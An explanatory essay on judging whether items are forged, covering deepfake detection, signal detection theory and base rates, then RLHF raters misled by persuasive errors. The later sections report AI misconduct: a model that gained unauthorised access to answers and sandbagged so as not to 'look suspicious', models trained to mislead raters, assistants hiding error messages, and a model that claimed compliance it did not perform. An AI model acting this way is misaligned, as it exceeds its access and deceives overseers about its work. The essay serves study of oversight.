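A later experiment found a large effect with video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that some of the earlier clips had been too familiar for a denial to work. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point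 scale, and the video about 0.9 points closer to "technically manipulated".

This is not a straightforward replication, because no group saw the politician stay silent. The difference could therefore come from the harm done by apologising, which confirms the drunkenness, as much as from the lie. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that doubts about the video account for only about a sixth of the difference, which fits the first explanation.

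Accusations from third parties can also make genuine material less credible. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people a genuine political speech about the European Union's Green Deal, followed for some by a bogus fact-check. Calling the speech misinformation or a deepfake made it less credible, and the effect was still present three days later among the 788 people who completed the second survey. The accusations did not change their views on the policy. Participants found the accusation of a deepfake less believable than the accusation of misinformation.

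Some viewers mistake authentic videos for deepfakes without being prompted to doubt them. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often did this when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original recording the only trustworthy protection against false claims that the recording is fake. The signature has to be made at the time of recording, because if it is added after the accusation, somebody could have forged the file before signing it.

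## Accepting, rejecting or checking an item

Investigating where an item came from takes time and money, and an evaluator who lacks either must still decide what to do with it. An editor who receives the clip of the official and the envelope must publish it, drop it or send a reporter to investigate. The best choice depends on the chance of forgery and how much harm each mistake would do.

### Sensitivity and criterion

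Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, separates an evaluator's ability to recognise forgeries from their readiness to reject items. Two editors may each reject 70% of forgeries, but if one of them also rejects 70% of genuine items, that editor cannot tell forgeries from genuine ones.

In the simplest version of the theory, each item makes the evaluator suspicious to some degree. For genuine items, suspicion follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For forgeries, it follows the same curve shifted up by d′, the evaluator's sensitivity. The two curves usually overlap, so some genuine items look more suspicious than some forgeries.

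The evaluator rejects every item above some cut-off. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves up to that cut-off, so an evaluator with a high criterion needs a lot of suspicion before rejecting anything. Researchers calculate both quantities from two observed rates:

d′ = z(share of forgeries rejected) − z(share of genuine items rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of forgeries rejected) + z(share of genuine items rejected)]

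Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table shows what evaluators with different sensitivities can achieve by changing the criterion.

| Genuine items rejected | Forgeries rejected if d′ = 2 | Forgeries rejected if d′ = 1 | Forgeries rejected if d′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 39% | 10% |
| 30% | 93% | 68% | 30% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% | 50% |

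The best criterion depends on the forgery rate, ε, and on two costs. Write A for the cost of a wrongful acceptance and R for the cost of a wrongful rejection. The evaluator should reject an item if its level of suspicion is more common among forgeries than among genuine items by a factor of at least

β = [(1 − ε) / ε] × (R / A)

For the bell curves above, the best criterion is therefore c = ln(β) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. If A is 9, R is 1 and 1% of items are forgeries, β is 11. The best criterion is then 1.2 for an evaluator whose sensitivity is 2, and 2.4 for one whose sensitivity is 1. The forgery rate should influence the decision more when the evaluator can learn less by looking.

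### When inspection reveals nothing

Perfect forgeries reduce sensitivity to zero. An evaluator who rejects a share r of all items then rejects the same share of the forgeries and of the genuine items, and the expected cost per item is

(1 − r) × ε × A + r × (1 − ε) × R

Becoming more suspicious raises r, which exchanges wrongful acceptances for wrongful rejections at a fixed rate. The cost is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end, and the evaluator should either accept everything or reject everything. Accepting is cheaper if εA is less than (1 − ε)R, which rearranges to

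ε < R / (A + R)

With costs of 9 for accepting a forgery and 1 for rejecting a genuine item, the threshold is 10%. The 20% threshold in the earlier inspection game would follow from costs of 4 and 1. (The rule takes ε as given. If forgers respond to how often people believe them, the evaluator has to use the rate that the chosen policy would produce.)

Once an evaluator has seen an item's content, they should replace ε with the forged share among items with that kind of content. In the earlier example, 48% of bribery clips were forged, even though only 2% of all clips were. An editor who considers publishing a forgery nine times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip should therefore refuse to publish a bribery clip.

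Someone with a different purpose could reasonably accept the same clip. For an investigator deciding whether to open a preliminary file, ignoring a genuine clip might be four times as bad as wasting a day on a fake, so the investigator would accept a clip with less than an 80% chance of being a forgery. The editor and the investigator can therefore act differently even if they agree that the clip has a 48% chance of being a forgery.

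### What a check is worth

Suppose the evaluator can pay for a conclusive check, which always establishes whether an item is forged. It is worth at most the expected loss from deciding without it, which is the smaller of 9ε and 1 − ε. The table compares this check with a weaker one that detects half of forgeries and never flags a genuine item as forged.

| Chance that the item is forged | Best choice without a check | Value of a conclusive check | Value of the weaker check |
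|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Accept | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5% | Accept | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 10% | Either | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 15% | Reject | 0.85 | 0.175 |
| 50% | Reject | 0.50 | 0 |

A conclusive check is most valuable at the threshold, where accepting and rejecting the item are equally good choices. If the check costs 0.3, the evaluator should check items whose chance of forgery is between 3.3% and 70%, accept anything below that range and reject anything above it.

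A check is worth doing only if some result would change the decision. The weaker check loses all its value well before the forgery rate reaches 50%. At 50%, a third of the items that pass the check are still forgeries, so the evaluator would reject them anyway.

The same principle gives the value of learning the forgery rate. Suppose ε is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Its mean, 25.5%, is above the threshold, so an evaluator who cannot learn the rate should reject everything, at an expected loss of 0.745 per item. An evaluator who learned the rate would accept everything if it was 1%, at an expected loss of 0.09, and reject everything if it was 50%, at an expected loss of 0.5. The average is 0.295, so learning the rate reduces the expected loss by 0.45 per item.

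For any single item, a conclusive check would be worth more than knowing the rate, at 0.745, but it settles only that item. Knowing the rate helps with every later item from the same source, so it would be worth 450 over a thousand items. A small audit would provide most of this benefit. Suppose the evaluator conclusively checked five random items, then accepted everything afterwards if all five were genuine and rejected everything otherwise. The expected loss per later item would fall to about 0.38.

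However, uncertainty about the rate does not always justify an audit. If the only possible rates were 20% and 50%, the evaluator would reject everything either way, so learning the true rate would not change the decision.

### How well people detect fakes

People seem to have low sensitivity to fakes, even imperfect ones. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5% (confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Accuracy averaged 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text.

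In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found an average of 56.1% for still images of faces across 36 studies with 13,197 participants. They conclude that people do better than chance, whereas Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance. The two averages are nearly the same, so they disagree mostly about statistical precision.

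For someone who favours neither answer, an accuracy of 56% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. Inspection by such a person is worth very little, since at the 10% threshold it would lower the expected loss per item only from 0.9 to about 0.79. If only 2% of items were forgeries, the best cut-off would be more than five standard deviations above the average genuine item, so the evaluator should practically ignore how items look.

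Accuracy at detecting fakes varies a great deal with the material. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) describes an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and got 62% right. The University of Florida (2026) reports a study in which people performed at chance on still photos of faces, while AI programs were up to 97% accurate. On video, the programs fell to chance and people outperformed them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants accepted about 27% of manipulated clips as genuine.

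People may do worse outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them to look for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers who received no warning were no more likely to notice something odd when they watched a deepfake of Tom Cruise than when they watched genuine videos. Other participants were told that at least one of five Cruise videos was fake, and 78.4% of them failed to single it out. Among those who chose just one video, 39.3% chose the fake, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and 60.7% chose a genuine one.

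### When fakes are rare

People searching for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

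The searchers do not seem to lose the ability to see the targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the searchers' criterion for reporting one was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

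Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested this directly with deepfakes in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024). About 180 people in each condition judged short, silent videos of faces and learned after each one whether they were right. When half the videos were fake, participants caught 73.3% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 28.1% of the genuine videos. When only a fifth were fake, they caught 54.8%. The criterion rose substantially, but sensitivity did not change significantly. Showing videos for only two seconds, degrading the picture or distracting the viewer also lowered the catch rate, to between 65% and 67%, but in those conditions sensitivity fell.

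Missing more fakes when fakes are rare is not necessarily a mistake. Participants had a sensitivity of about 1.29 in the first condition. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion at that sensitivity is 0 when half the videos are fake and about 1.1 when a fifth are. A catch rate of 54.8% implies that participants moved to a criterion of only about 0.5, so they arguably did not become trusting enough. But if accepting a fake were nine times as bad as rejecting a genuine video, the best criterion would be about −0.6, and participants should have become more suspicious than they were at the start.

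These experiments gave people feedback, so they probably overstate how well people would adjust to a low forgery rate in ordinary life. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was considerably larger when people learned after each trial whether they were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to put more of the ambiguous cases in the rare category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes both effects and tests for them in people looking for cancerous cells in images of blood.

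Someone who accepts a perfect forgery will usually receive no feedback, so they could wrongly conclude from experience that forgeries are rare.

Josephs and colleagues also removed any deepfake that they could not tell from the original, so their catch rates do not cover the best fakes. The same limit applies to two remedies that worked well in their experiments. A majority vote on each video was right 84% of the time when half the videos were fake, and software that exaggerated visual flaws raised individuals' catch rate to about 95%. Neither remedy would help against a perfect forgery, which has no flaws to exaggerate and would leave every voter guessing.

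### Why people believe by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They start to assess honesty only when something triggers suspicion, such as a known motive to lie. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues explain in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) that people spontaneously question what they hear in everyday interactions less than 10% of the time, and that merely asking them whether a statement is accurate may make them suspicious.

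This policy is sensible when most messages are honest and checking them takes a lot of time or money. It amounts to accepting everything, which is the best choice for someone who cannot tell forged messages from honest ones, as long as the forged share is below the threshold. It works badly for the rare kinds of message that forgers prefer, unless the subject itself makes the recipient suspicious.

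Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed a simple model of what this does to accuracy in 2001. On his website, Levine gives the formula in words, which amounts to

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reports that, across studies with 24,483 judges, people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. With these rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 54% if half of all messages are honest, 59.6% if 90% are, and 48.4% if only 10% are. The judges are equally good at telling truths from lies in all three cases, with a sensitivity of about 0.2. Someone who believed every message would be right 90% of the time when 90% of messages are honest. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of skill unless one also knows what share of the messages were honest.

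Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose roughly linearly with that share in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61.

The Park–Levine model treats the accuracy on truths and the accuracy on lies as fixed, which seems to conflict with the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, the catch rate fell by 18 percentage points when fakes became rarer, but under the model it would stay the same. Feedback probably explains the difference. Someone who never finds out which messages were lies has little reason to change their criterion, whereas the people who judged deepfakes learned the answer every time.

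*Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015) objects to the model from the standpoint of interpersonal deception theory, which emphasises how liars and listeners respond to each other. The concern seems particularly relevant to forgery. If forgers improve their methods as they become more numerous, accuracy on forgeries will fall along with the share of honest items, and total accuracy will drop faster than the straight line the model predicts.

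Experiments may also understate how trusting people are. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* notes that telling participants to expect some fakes itself triggers suspicion, so the bias towards answering "real" may be stronger in daily life. Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI and opens with students who used references an AI had invented. Presumably nothing about the references had prompted them to check.

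### Warnings and training

Warning people about fakes may make them less trusting of news in general without making them better at recognising fakes. Tulin and colleagues tested this with 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched videos explaining how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art. Participants then judged whether online news was genuine. Those who had seen the videos called more of it false but were no better at telling genuine news from fake news.

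The participants were already slightly inclined to call news false, unlike the judges of lies and deepfake faces, who lean towards believing. A meta-analysis of news studies that Tulin and colleagues cite likewise finds that people recognise false news more reliably than true news. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every audience is too trusting. In one set of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, the most common misinformation concerning deepfakes was the claim that real media were fake, according to Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*

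Warnings can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), telling participants about typical flaws in audiovisual deepfakes and the harm deepfakes can do had no significant effect on detection, but warned participants seemed more confident. Average confidence in the study was 77.6%, and average accuracy was 65.6%.

A general loss of trust can sometimes help, however. If forgeries are perfect, a warning about appearances can't help people recognise them by looking, so it can only change their criterion for accepting items. A stricter criterion helps if people had been accepting items with a forged share above their threshold, and does harm if the share was below it. A warning about anonymous clips of political scandals could therefore be useful, while a warning about "the news" would mostly cause wrongful rejections.

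Training works better than warnings in some recent studies. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a programme that teaches people, among other things, to ignore supposed warning signs such as smooth skin or a smile. In tests with more than 600 participants, it raised people's accuracy from below chance to above chance. They caught more fakes and wrongly rejected fewer genuine faces, so their sensitivity must have improved.

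Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to use their overall impression of a face instead of looking for particular flaws. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and untrained viewers often take these qualities as signs that a face is human. Accuracy rose by nearly 30% after less than an hour of training, according to the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*.

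The faces came from a generator called StyleGAN. In PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026), Dawel says the researchers still need to find out whether the training works on other AI faces. It may not, since a developer could make a generator produce less attractive and less symmetrical faces. Results are also weaker across the wider research. Average accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection was 65% in the analysis by Diel and colleagues and 62% in the one by Stockner and colleagues. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results from attempts to help people detect deepfakes.

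### AI overseers that reject correct work

Organisations increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another, and the overseeing model can also have a badly placed criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an overseer is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a detailed log of how the other model supposedly reached it.

One study used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. An assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets every requirement or one that fails exactly one, and an overseer must accept or reject the recommendation. When the restaurant fails a requirement, the displayed reviews always include one that reveals the failure.

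Chen and colleagues changed only how they presented the recommendation and the reviews. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no log, with a four-step summary, with a walk-through of every requirement, and with an even longer walk-through. The longest log also included a statement that the assistant had re-examined the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated. In half of the cases, each review had a label naming its restaurant. Five models judged each version three times, producing 4,551 usable judgments.

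The overseers caught 99.3% of the planted errors without a log and 100% with the most elaborate one, and in 98% of these cases they named the requirement that the restaurant had failed. But the logs made most of them much more likely to reject correct recommendations.

| Overseer (reviews without labels) | Correct work rejected, no log | Correct work rejected, most elaborate log |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
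| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

Across all five models, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could easily look like a loss of ability. Sensitivity actually stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. (With nearly every error caught, the exact sensitivity figures depend heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates. The rise in wrongful rejections does not.)

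Labelling each review with its restaurant was an easy fix for part of the problem. Without labels, overseers explained about 60% of wrongful rejections by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, they stopped giving that explanation, and Qwen's wrongful rejections under the most elaborate log fell from 96% to 65%. The log still had an effect, since Qwen rejected only 25% of correct work when it had labels and no log. Overseers often treated a lack of proof as proof of a mistake, rejecting a recommendation because no review confirmed that it met one of the requirements.

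Asking the overseer how sure it is would not have solved this. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it was wrong, so a human reviewer could have used it to decide which rejections to check.

Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of wrong decision does. Without labels, adding a detailed log reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection when half of all work is flawed, or about 135 times as much when a tenth is flawed.

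The experiment covers one kind of task and only errors that the overseer could find in the evidence on the screen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a log might still fail to show an error if the review that would reveal it were missing or hard to find. If right and wrong answers looked the same to the overseer, greater suspicion would catch more errors only by rejecting correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

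## Human raters judging persuasive model outputs

Many AI developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will like. The original model then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. Developers use a reward model because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. But the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes, so if raters approve some kinds of wrong answers, RLHF may make those answers more common.

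### How a persuasive error resembles a forgery

A wrong answer that looks correct to a rater has much the same effect as a perfect forgery, because reading it gives the rater no reason to reject it.

Unlike a forgery, a persuasive error can arise without intent, as when a model gives a confident wrong answer because raters approved of similar answers during training. Deliberate deception can happen too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts an episode, documented by Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In both cases, the rater faces the same problem of a wrong answer that looks right.

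Most persuasive errors are also imperfect forgeries. A wrong proof contains a false step, and a faulty program fails on some input, so a rater with more time, more skill or better tools might find the mistake. Whether an error is persuasive therefore depends on the rater and the working conditions. But if raters see only a summary of what a model did, good and bad work can produce identical summaries, and raters can't tell them apart however long they spend reading.

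Knowing an item's source also helps less than it does with forged clips. Correct answers and persuasive errors come from the same model, so a rater who knows the source still doesn't know whether the answer is correct.

### How training can make persuasive errors more common

Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 30% contain obvious errors and 10% contain persuasive errors. Raters approve 80% of the correct outputs, 10% of the obvious errors and 95% of the persuasive ones. In each round of training, every kind of output becomes more or less common according to how often raters approve it:

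new share = old share × approval rate for that kind / overall approval rate

(A developer could get this result by keeping only the approved outputs and training the model to imitate them.)

| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious errors | Persuasive errors | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 61% |
| 1 | 79% | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.6% | 19% | 82% |
| 5 | 72% | almost none | 28% | 84% |
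| 10 | 52% | almost none | 48% | 87% |

At the start, there is one persuasive error for every six correct outputs. Each round multiplies that ratio by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so after ten rounds there are about 0.93 persuasive errors for every correct output.

The first two rounds improve the model by removing nearly all the obvious errors. After that, accuracy falls while the approval rate keeps rising. A developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress, even though the final model is right less often than the original.

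Approval also becomes worse evidence that an output is correct. Raters initially approve 80% of the correct outputs and about 31% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.80 / 0.3125, or about 2.6. After ten rounds, they approve 95% of the wrong outputs and the ratio falls to 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so an approval is now slight evidence that the output is wrong. The raters have not changed, but training has removed errors that they could recognise.

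This result depends on raters approving persuasive errors more often than correct answers. If they approved 80% of both, there would still be one persuasive error for every six correct outputs after ten rounds, and persuasive errors would make up 14% of all outputs. If they approved 75% of persuasive errors and 80% of correct answers, there would be about one persuasive error for every eleven correct outputs. A wrong answer can look better than a correct one because it doesn't have to fit the facts, which may be complicated or uncertain, and so can be whatever reads best.

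These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured such approval rates for a real training run, and real outputs do not fall into three fixed groups. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which has an effect similar to stopping after a few rounds. But real training can also produce kinds of persuasive error that were too rare to notice at the start.

### An experiment with real raters

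*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether a model's answers are harder for raters to judge after RLHF.

In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each rater had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage, question and argument on screen. The researchers hired the 35 raters online. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

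In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program on them. In both tasks, the researchers used 250 questions and did not tell raters whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a "task-specific" reward model, which imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they simulated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

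Raters' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after each of the three kinds of training, but the outputs were barely more accurate. Raters also made more mistakes.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 2.4, 1.5 |
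| Questions, general | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 2.1, 1.4 |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 3.4, 2.1 |

The last column follows from the rates of wrongful acceptance. Raters can approve at most 100% of correct outputs, so the likelihood ratio of an approval with the task-specific reward was at most 1 / 0.410 before training and 1 / 0.651 after it.

The true ratios were probably much lower. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the error rates imply that the ratio fell from roughly 1.35 to 0.74 with the task-specific reward. An approval would then have gone from weak evidence that an answer was right to weak evidence that it was wrong. This estimate is rough, partly because Wen and colleagues calculated wrongful acceptance only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

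The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original (558 seconds compared with 540), so they were not simply trying less hard. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, an incorrect program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

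Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

### Was the training realistic?

The rewards may have been far more flawed than those in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result.

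To fit the passages into memory, the training code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could score only how good the argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. In a rerun of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

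Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy after training was above 70%, up from about 50% in the original experiment.

They changed several things at once, so they also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the passage. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The new model or prompts were apparently enough to remove it, so the original result may be quite fragile.

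The critique has important gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that reward model had not seen the passages either. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered.

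A more accurate model could still be more misleading when it is wrong. Suppose the corrected model were right 70% of the time and raters accepted 65% of its wrong answers. About 20% of its outputs would then be errors that raters accepted, about the same as for the original model before training, because raters would miss a larger share of the errors but see fewer of them.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real raters do not have time to check long documents and they wanted to study what happens when such raters supervise a model. They still consider the deception unintended because they had not prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive human raters, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford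 to do otherwise.

The first part of this reply is reasonable, but it explains only why the reward model lacked the passage. The raters' hurry does not justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid hiding it, and the paper did not mention this.

The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about an extreme case, in which neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth and training can improve only how convincing the answers are. Something similar could happen with questions too difficult for both the model and its raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

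### Work that raters cannot see

An AI assistant that installs software or searches the web may take hundreds of steps, and the rater sees only a few of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when raters have to guess the rest.

In their model, s stands for everything that happened, o for what the rater sees, and G(s) for how good s really was. After seeing o, the rater gives each possible course of events a probability, B(s | o). The apparent value of the work is the average value of these possibilities, weighted by the rater's beliefs:

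apparent value of o = sum over every possible s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The rater compares two pieces of work and tends to choose the one with the higher apparent value. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours whatever behaviour has the highest apparent value on average. (They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0. If the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped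 the installation, so the rater estimates the outcome's value at −2.

Reporting errors is worth 2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding them is worth 1 but looks to the rater like 4, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. In this example, that would happen with any rater who thought the chance of a hidden failure was below 62.5%.

The rater's 25% corresponds to a belief about the forged share. It might have been accurate before training. Once the assistant has learned to attempt every installation and hide every error, there is a failure behind every silent log, so the correct figure is 100%. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian who always knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not be fooled on average, but they consider that assumption unrealistic.

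Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the best possible behaviour would, which raises its apparent value. In the other failure, overjustification, the assistant makes the rater underestimate its work by less than the best possible behaviour would, but does worse work to achieve this. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, which leaves no time to plan next week.

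A second installation example can produce both failures. By default, the software records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. Suppose it works 90% of the time, and success is worth 10, or 8 if the assistant also prints a long log that the user doesn't want. A failed or skipped installation is worth 0. The table shows how each option looks to two raters who disagree about how likely silence is to mean success.

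| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent value to a rater who says 60% | Apparent value to a rater who says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and records only errors | 9 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Installs and prints everything | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The sceptical rater teaches the assistant to print everything (overjustification), while the trusting rater teaches it to skip the installation (deceptive inflation). No level of trust makes the best behaviour look best, because skipping the installation produces the same lack of output without any risk of an error message. Lang and colleagues found both results in simulations of a similar example.

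Their main theorem is that if the behaviour RLHF rewards most is not truly the best, and the best behaviour is not also among those it rewards most, then the most rewarded behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The behaviour RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so this difference must be larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger or its average underestimate smaller. A larger overestimate combined with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate combined with a lower true value is overjustification.

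The theorem does not give the size of either failure, and it assumes that raters are consistent apart from some random noise. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. In three of four small simulated tests, training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. But even with unlimited feedback, the developer might still be unable to identify the rater's preferences. Two different sets of preferences can give the same apparent value to everything a rater might see, and the rater would then make the same choices under both.

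### Can raters tell whether a model followed instructions?

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a small study, tested raters on this kind of hidden behaviour. It examined whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each file individually instead of processing them all at once. The final report may look the same either way, but a log of the model's actions shows what it did. Under default conditions, none of six models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

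Shin asked non-expert volunteers to classify 29 items as genuine, partial or false compliance. Nine of the volunteers saw only the models' text. The model had followed the instructions in 15 items, and the majority of raters recognised none of these. Agreement between the raters was only slightly better than chance.

The result of 0 out of 15 is less bad than it sounds, because a majority of nine people guessing at random among three categories would pick the right one only about 14% of the time. They would miss all 15 items about one time in ten. The raters might also have suspected false compliance in nearly every item, in which case the result would reflect their threshold for suspicion rather than their ability to tell the categories apart. The paper does not give the majority's results for the other 14 items, which would help distinguish these explanations.

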